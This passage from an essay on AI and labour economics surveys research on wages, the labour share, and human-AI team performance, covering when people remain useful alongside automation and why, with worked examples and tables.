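Restrepo expects the speed of the change to depend on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, workers move gradually out of each task as machines take it over. If know-how is the limit and compute is plentiful, firms adopt each new system immediately. Pay then drops suddenly, as the lens maker's value to the firm did, when machines learn the last task a group of workers could do.

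### Limits on what compute can replace

Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Thompson and colleagues expect this progress to run into limits too. A machine may also be able to do a task years before it can do it more cheaply than a person. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

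These are good reasons to expect a slow transition, but they affect the end point only if compute stops growing. Restrepo's conclusions about wages and the labour share don't depend on when the transition happens.

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) argues that physical work could keep the labour share above zero. The paradox in his title is that movements people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, can take a computer far more calculation than mathematics does. Restrepo lets α differ from task to task, though Bara misreads him as giving all work the same α. Bara differs in allowing α to be infinite for some essential physical tasks. If machines can never do them, people remain a bottleneck. In his model, if such tasks account for half the value of output, labour keeps half of all income forever.

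A very large α only delays the outcome, though it could protect workers for a lifetime. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines can take over the mental work after 11.5 years and start on the physical work after 92. In his table, the labour share is zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17% at that point and a gradual decline afterwards.

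For the next few years, the distinction between mental and physical work may matter more than the long-run case in which machines can do all work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the economy to 2030 on the assumption that AI affects only mental work. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of that work by 2030. Pay in mental occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Nearly one in five workers in mental occupations is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues assign no probability to this scenario. Rapid progress in robotics would undermine the gains of workers in the other occupations.

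Another objection is that customers value some work because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, since spectators pay partly to see human struggle, as they do in chess. They accept that the economy could still grow without human labour. In his slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo answers that sport and art have to compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even an art form everyone treasured would bring growing wages only to a select few.

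Albrecht is more hopeful. He imagines that 85% of spending goes on things that involve no human labour, and that labour accounts for at least 30% of the cost of the rest, such as care for the elderly, live performance and skilled trades. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. The 15% is an assumption, and the dispute is about whether it would last. The best argument that it wouldn't, which Albrecht himself describes, comes from the economist Philip Trammell. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, because companies kept inventing other drinks. AI could likewise keep inventing things to buy, so that human services take up a shrinking share of spending.

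Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that people will be needed to check what AI produces. They expect the human time available for checking to limit growth, and warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots. If checking remained a bottleneck that only people could relieve, however much compute firms used, Restrepo's first assumption would be false. But a computer can already check a mathematical proof more reliably than a referee can, so the argument has to be made separately for each kind of work.

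People could also keep some work for themselves by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these jobs, such as those of judges and priests, "nostalgic jobs". If there are enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. If there are only a few, everyone will compete for them and the pay will be poor, unless the law also sets wages.

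## What decides whether a person still adds something

Weavers kept tying broken threads for more than a century after the power loom arrived, while local telephone operators could lose their work in one night. The table compares the main cases by conditions that might explain such differences.

| Worker | What machines took over | What people kept | Did demand grow? | Cheap to check? | What rules required | How long people stayed useful |
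|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory weavers | Weaving motions | Broken threads, jams | Yes, for about a century | Yes | Nothing | Over a century |
| Local telephone operators | Connecting calls | Long-distance calls, enquiries | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Until the local cutover |
| Bank tellers | Handling cash | Sales, dealing with people | Yes, then it fell | Yes | Nothing | Still useful, but fewer |
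| Airline pilots | Routine flying, navigation | Supervision, emergencies | Yes | Partly | Two pilots | Still useful |
| Taxi drivers | City driving | Remote advice, cleaning, rescue | Unclear | Only over millions of miles | No driverless Waymo cars on California freeways | Probably no longer useful for avoiding crashes on city streets |
| Chess players helping engines | Calculating moves | Research, choosing between engines | Little paid demand | Yes | No engines in ordinary play | About 10 years in games of an hour or two, 20 with days per move |
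| Radiologists | Flagging and sorting scans | Final reading, procedures, advice | Yes | No | A physician's final read, for American public insurance | Still useful |
| Programmers | Writing code | Specifying, reviewing | Less than output of code | Partly | Mostly custom | Still useful |
| Mathematicians | Finding and checking proofs | Choosing questions, explaining | Unclear | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Very little | Some 2026 proofs needed no help |

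Growing demand alone does not protect workers, since the telephone network kept growing while exchanges dismissed their operators. Workers seem to be at greater risk when the machine's output is easy to check. Callers, chess players and mathematicians with a proof checker can all quickly tell whether the machine was right, and machines can now do the central task alone in all three trades. But cloth was also easy to inspect, and weavers stayed because the loom could not tie a thread. The effect of legal requirements is harder to judge, because the pilots and radiologists required by law are also useful. The nine trades can suggest such conditions, but they are too few to test them.

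### Teams and their stronger member

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. The experiments measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

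When people were better than the AI alone, human-AI teams outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the teams did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

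In over 95% of these systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work, too few to show whether dividing the work is better. About a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. On those tasks, teams did slightly better than their stronger member alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

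The experiments were published by June 2023, so few of them provide much evidence about chatbots and none provide any about today's agents. The same researchers have since used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments may explain this. The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, and checked only small samples of the agents' work.

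People may contribute more when they can converse with an AI than when it gives them a single piece of advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions on mathematics, physics and morals. Alone, people got 55.5% right, the language model GPT-4o 71% and a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, 39%. After adjustment for question difficulty, talking to GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and talking to Llama raised them by 16. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In separate experiments where people received advice but could not reply, they did worse on every question the AI got wrong than people working alone.

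This is the best evidence against the view that people become a burden as soon as the AI is better than they are. But the models are old, and a model that answered nearly every question correctly would leave people little to add. Some of the gain may come from giving the AI several attempts, which a program could do without a person.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI. Those who worked well with AI were better at inferring what it knew. The amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament had a similar skill, since they knew which positions each engine misjudged.

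### Information the AI lacks

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why a person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. In its model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from separate pieces of evidence, some of which both have. Even a person who combines the two estimates perfectly can improve on the AI only with evidence the AI lacks. If the person treats the AI's estimate as an independent opinion, they count the shared evidence twice.

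In an invented example, a valuer estimates the price of a house from ten equally informative pieces of evidence, such as the state of the roof and what the house next door sold for. With no evidence, the average squared error would be 1. With n pieces it is

error = 1 / (1 + n/10)

so the valuer alone has an error of 0.5. An AI makes its own estimate, and half of its evidence is evidence she already has. If she combines the two estimates as though nothing overlapped, her error is

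error = 1/T + 2s/T²

T is 1 plus a tenth of the total number of pieces, counting shared ones twice, and s is a tenth of the number shared. The first term is the error she would have if nothing overlapped, and the second is the error the overlap adds.

| AI's pieces of evidence | Shared with the valuer | Error of AI alone | Error of valuer who double-counts | Error of valuer who combines perfectly |
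|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.714 | 0.486 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

With ten pieces of evidence each, the valuer and the AI do better together than either does alone, even if she double-counts. Once the AI has more than about 14 pieces, it does better without her. At 16, she still has two pieces that the AI lacks, but the harm from her double-counting outweighs their benefit. At 20, the AI has all her evidence, so even combining their judgments perfectly adds nothing.

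She could do better if the AI showed her its evidence as well as its estimate. If the AI had 16 pieces of evidence, she could count each of the 18 different pieces they have between them once, which would reduce the error to 0.357. This supports Autor and Manyika's complaint about diagnostic tools that give no reasons.

The result also depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. If she double-counts the evidence they share, even a weak AI helps her when she has less than half of its evidence, but a weak AI makes her worse than she would be alone when she has more than half. In this example, when she has more than three quarters, combining her judgment with the AI's is never the best choice, however good the AI is.

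Amin and colleagues conclude that if people never learn to use an AI properly, a good enough AI will eventually do better alone than with their help. It is a big assumption that people never learn, but the radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI did double-count evidence that the AI had already taken into account.

### Feedback and checking

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically did about 30 trials in one session and never learned the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. When the AI explained its advice and people got feedback, teams tended to beat their stronger member by about 0.3. With explanations but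 no feedback, they tended to fall short by about as much. The positive result is promising but tentative, because it rests on only 24 comparisons and no experiment varied only feedback.

Even if feedback helps people, it may not keep them useful for long, because engineers can train the AI on the same correct answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. People should therefore stay useful longer on work where nobody can quickly tell good from bad, although it is also hard to tell whether they are helping with such work.

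Better AI also gives people less reason to check it carefully. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher, points out in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that workers put in less effort when they rarely find a mistake. Suppose a worker wants $2 for each careful check, but the employer pays only for mistakes found. The reward per mistake then has to be at least $20 if one result in ten is wrong, and $2,000 if one in a thousand is. An employer who pays a fixed salary instead may get a reviewer who approves everything, and would have trouble noticing.

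### The cost of the last few per cent

An AI that could replace a person completely may cost too much to build. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, note that AI systems improve with more data and computing, but by less and less. Going from good to nearly perfect can therefore cost far more than getting to good. They argue that a firm will often do best to stop improving the AI partway and pay people to do the rest of the work.

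In an invented example, a firm spends $100,000 a year on wages for inspecting parts, and the only cost of the AI is developing it:

| Share of work automated | Yearly cost of AI | Wages still needed | Total for one firm alone | Total per firm if 100 firms share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,050 |
| 95% | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $5,250 |
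| All | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $1,500 |

A firm that builds its own system should automate 80% of the work and keep some inspectors, but a hundred firms that share one system should automate all of it.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks. If each firm built its own system, automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, and it would mostly be partial. Sharing a system across the economy would raise that figure sharply, and firms that adopted a shared system would typically leave people only a small part of each task.

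They still expect partial automation to last in many jobs. Their reasoning is strongest where each firm's work is so unusual that it needs its own data and training. It is weaker for work that a general model can already do, because the developer spreads the cost of building the model over millions of customers.

### Judgment about what to attempt

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish skill at carrying out a task from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is seeing what is worth attempting or improving. Payoff judgment is deciding what to do with a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. In their model, a better tool makes skill at carrying out a task less valuable but always makes opportunity judgment more valuable. It usually makes payoff judgment more valuable too, unless people respond by putting in much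 less effort themselves.

In a simple version, a designer keeps improving a product until she can't see anything else to improve. The value of her work is

value = γM / (1 − γ)

γ is the chance that she spots another improvement each time she looks, and M is the net gain from each one. A designer with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and one with a γ of 0.8 makes four. If each is worth $100, their work is worth $100 and $400. A tool that raises the gain to $300 makes it worth $300 and $1,200, so the gap between them grows from $300 to $900.

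A fully automatic system must use judgment its makers fixed in advance. If its chance of spotting an improvement is 0.6, it makes only 1.5 improvements on average. To match the better designer, it would have to gain about 2.7 times as much from each one. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they increase the value of the judgment the automatic system lacks.

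This argument holds only while tools improve faster at carrying out tasks than at choosing them. Agrawal and colleagues support it with the slow automation of telephone exchanges, but AT&T's delay had little to do with operators' judgment. The evidence from mathematics in 2026 is mixed, since DeepMind's agents gained from Pagano's idea but also wrote papers without such help.

### Expertise and new tasks

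A person can remain necessary and still earn less. The rise in accounting clerks' pay and the fall in inventory clerks' pay fit a wider pattern that Autor and Thompson found in 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 (*Expertise*, 2025). They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and used how specialised each task's vocabulary was to estimate the expertise it required. Where automation removed an occupation's easier tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. Where it removed the harder tasks, pay fell and employment rose, because more people could do the remaining work.

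The effect can reverse within one occupation. Autor and Thompson describe how software took over much of the thinking in Amazon's warehouses and left the physical work to people. Amazon now wants robots to do the physical work too, so warehouse jobs may become fewer, more technical and better paid.

By this reasoning, programmers who can review difficult code should do well as long as agents can't review it themselves. A mathematician left with only routine teaching might keep a job but lose the extra pay for being able to prove hard theorems. However, Autor and Thompson's model assumes that people must do whatever tasks automation leaves, and their data end before AI could do much expert work.

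People may also find work in tasks that did not exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect because it returns people displaced by automation to production. The effect weakened over the three decades they studied, while displacement accelerated. People in new kinds of work still earn more, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, because few others have the necessary expertise. Public policy can help create such work, as the building of American war plants in the 1940s seems to have done.

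But new work often goes to different people. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and they doubt that new expertise will necessarily appear fast enough to make up for what is lost to AI.

AI may also take the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage. In the past, people often had that advantage because nobody had yet built a machine for the task. A general AI system may be able to attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it. For example, reviewing agents' code was a growing task for programmers, but AI soon took on much of that too. In Restrepo's later model, machines can do every kind of work, so inventing new kinds would not restore labour's share of income.

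### Accountability and consent

People may want a human involved even if that wouldn't improve the result. Agrawal and colleagues cite work on military AI in which humans would remain as moral agents or as fail-safes. A fail-safe is useful only if the person sometimes prevents a disaster, so that reason disappears if the machine becomes reliable enough. The moral reason remains, because someone may think a human should decide whether to kill, however accurate the machine is.

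Accountability means that somebody has to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. This doesn't have to be the operator; Air France and Airbus were convicted over the crash of Flight 447. A radiologist who does little more than sign AI-drafted reports gives patients someone to blame, but she can't have looked closely at most of the scans. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give a named person the time and authority to stop a system, but not to employ someone merely to sign.

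Consent has to come from the people a decision affects. A defendant may reasonably object to a sentence chosen by software, even if the software is more consistent than a judge. But passengers eventually accepted lifts without operators, and Waymo's customers choose to ride in driverless cars. Cyclists who share the road with those cars have not agreed to their use, so a government has to decide for them.

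Paid work spreads income widely because most adults have labour that somebody wants to buy. Autor and Thompson fear that democracy would become less stable if that ended. That risk is a reason to make sure people have incomes and political power, but it does not require keeping an operator beside every machine.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and institutions change than on AI's abilities. They don't want to preserve every existing rule, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, if AI finds new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to speed up the trials without making them less safe.

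AT&T took sixty years to convert to dialling, which fits their view, but the software company that doubled its pull requests took little more than two years to change how it reviewed code. The company could set its own review practices, whereas an American hospital that wanted scans read without a human would need Medicare to change its payment rules first.
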